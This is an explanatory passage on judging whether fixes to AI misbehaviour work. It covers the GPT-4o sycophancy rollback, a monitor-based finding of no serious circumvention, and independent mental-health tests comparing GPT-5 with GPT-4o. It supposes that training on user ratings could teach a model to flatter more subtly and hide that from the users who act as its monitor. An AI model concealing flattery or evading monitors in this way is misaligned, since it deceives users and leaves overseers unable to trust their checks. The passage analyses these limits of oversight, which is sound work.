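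The argument applies only to fixes that retrain the model. When OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, it brought back old weights, so the model had no opportunity to learn concealment. Training on users' ratings could teach concealment, because the users then act as the monitor. A model that loses reward whenever people notice they are being flattered could learn to flatter them more subtly, and complaints would fall. There is no evidence that this happened to ChatGPT, but a drop in complaints couldn't rule it out.

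In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to its long-running model. This finding has a similar limitation because it depends heavily on a monitor that the company built after the earlier incidents. When OpenAI replayed some of those incidents, the monitor missed only minor misbehaviour, but replaying known failures can't show how well the monitor would catch new ones.

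Tests of the new version that don't rely on the developer's monitor are better evidence that a problem has been fixed. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The newer model was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, so the improvement was more than a drop in complaints. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the Times that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.
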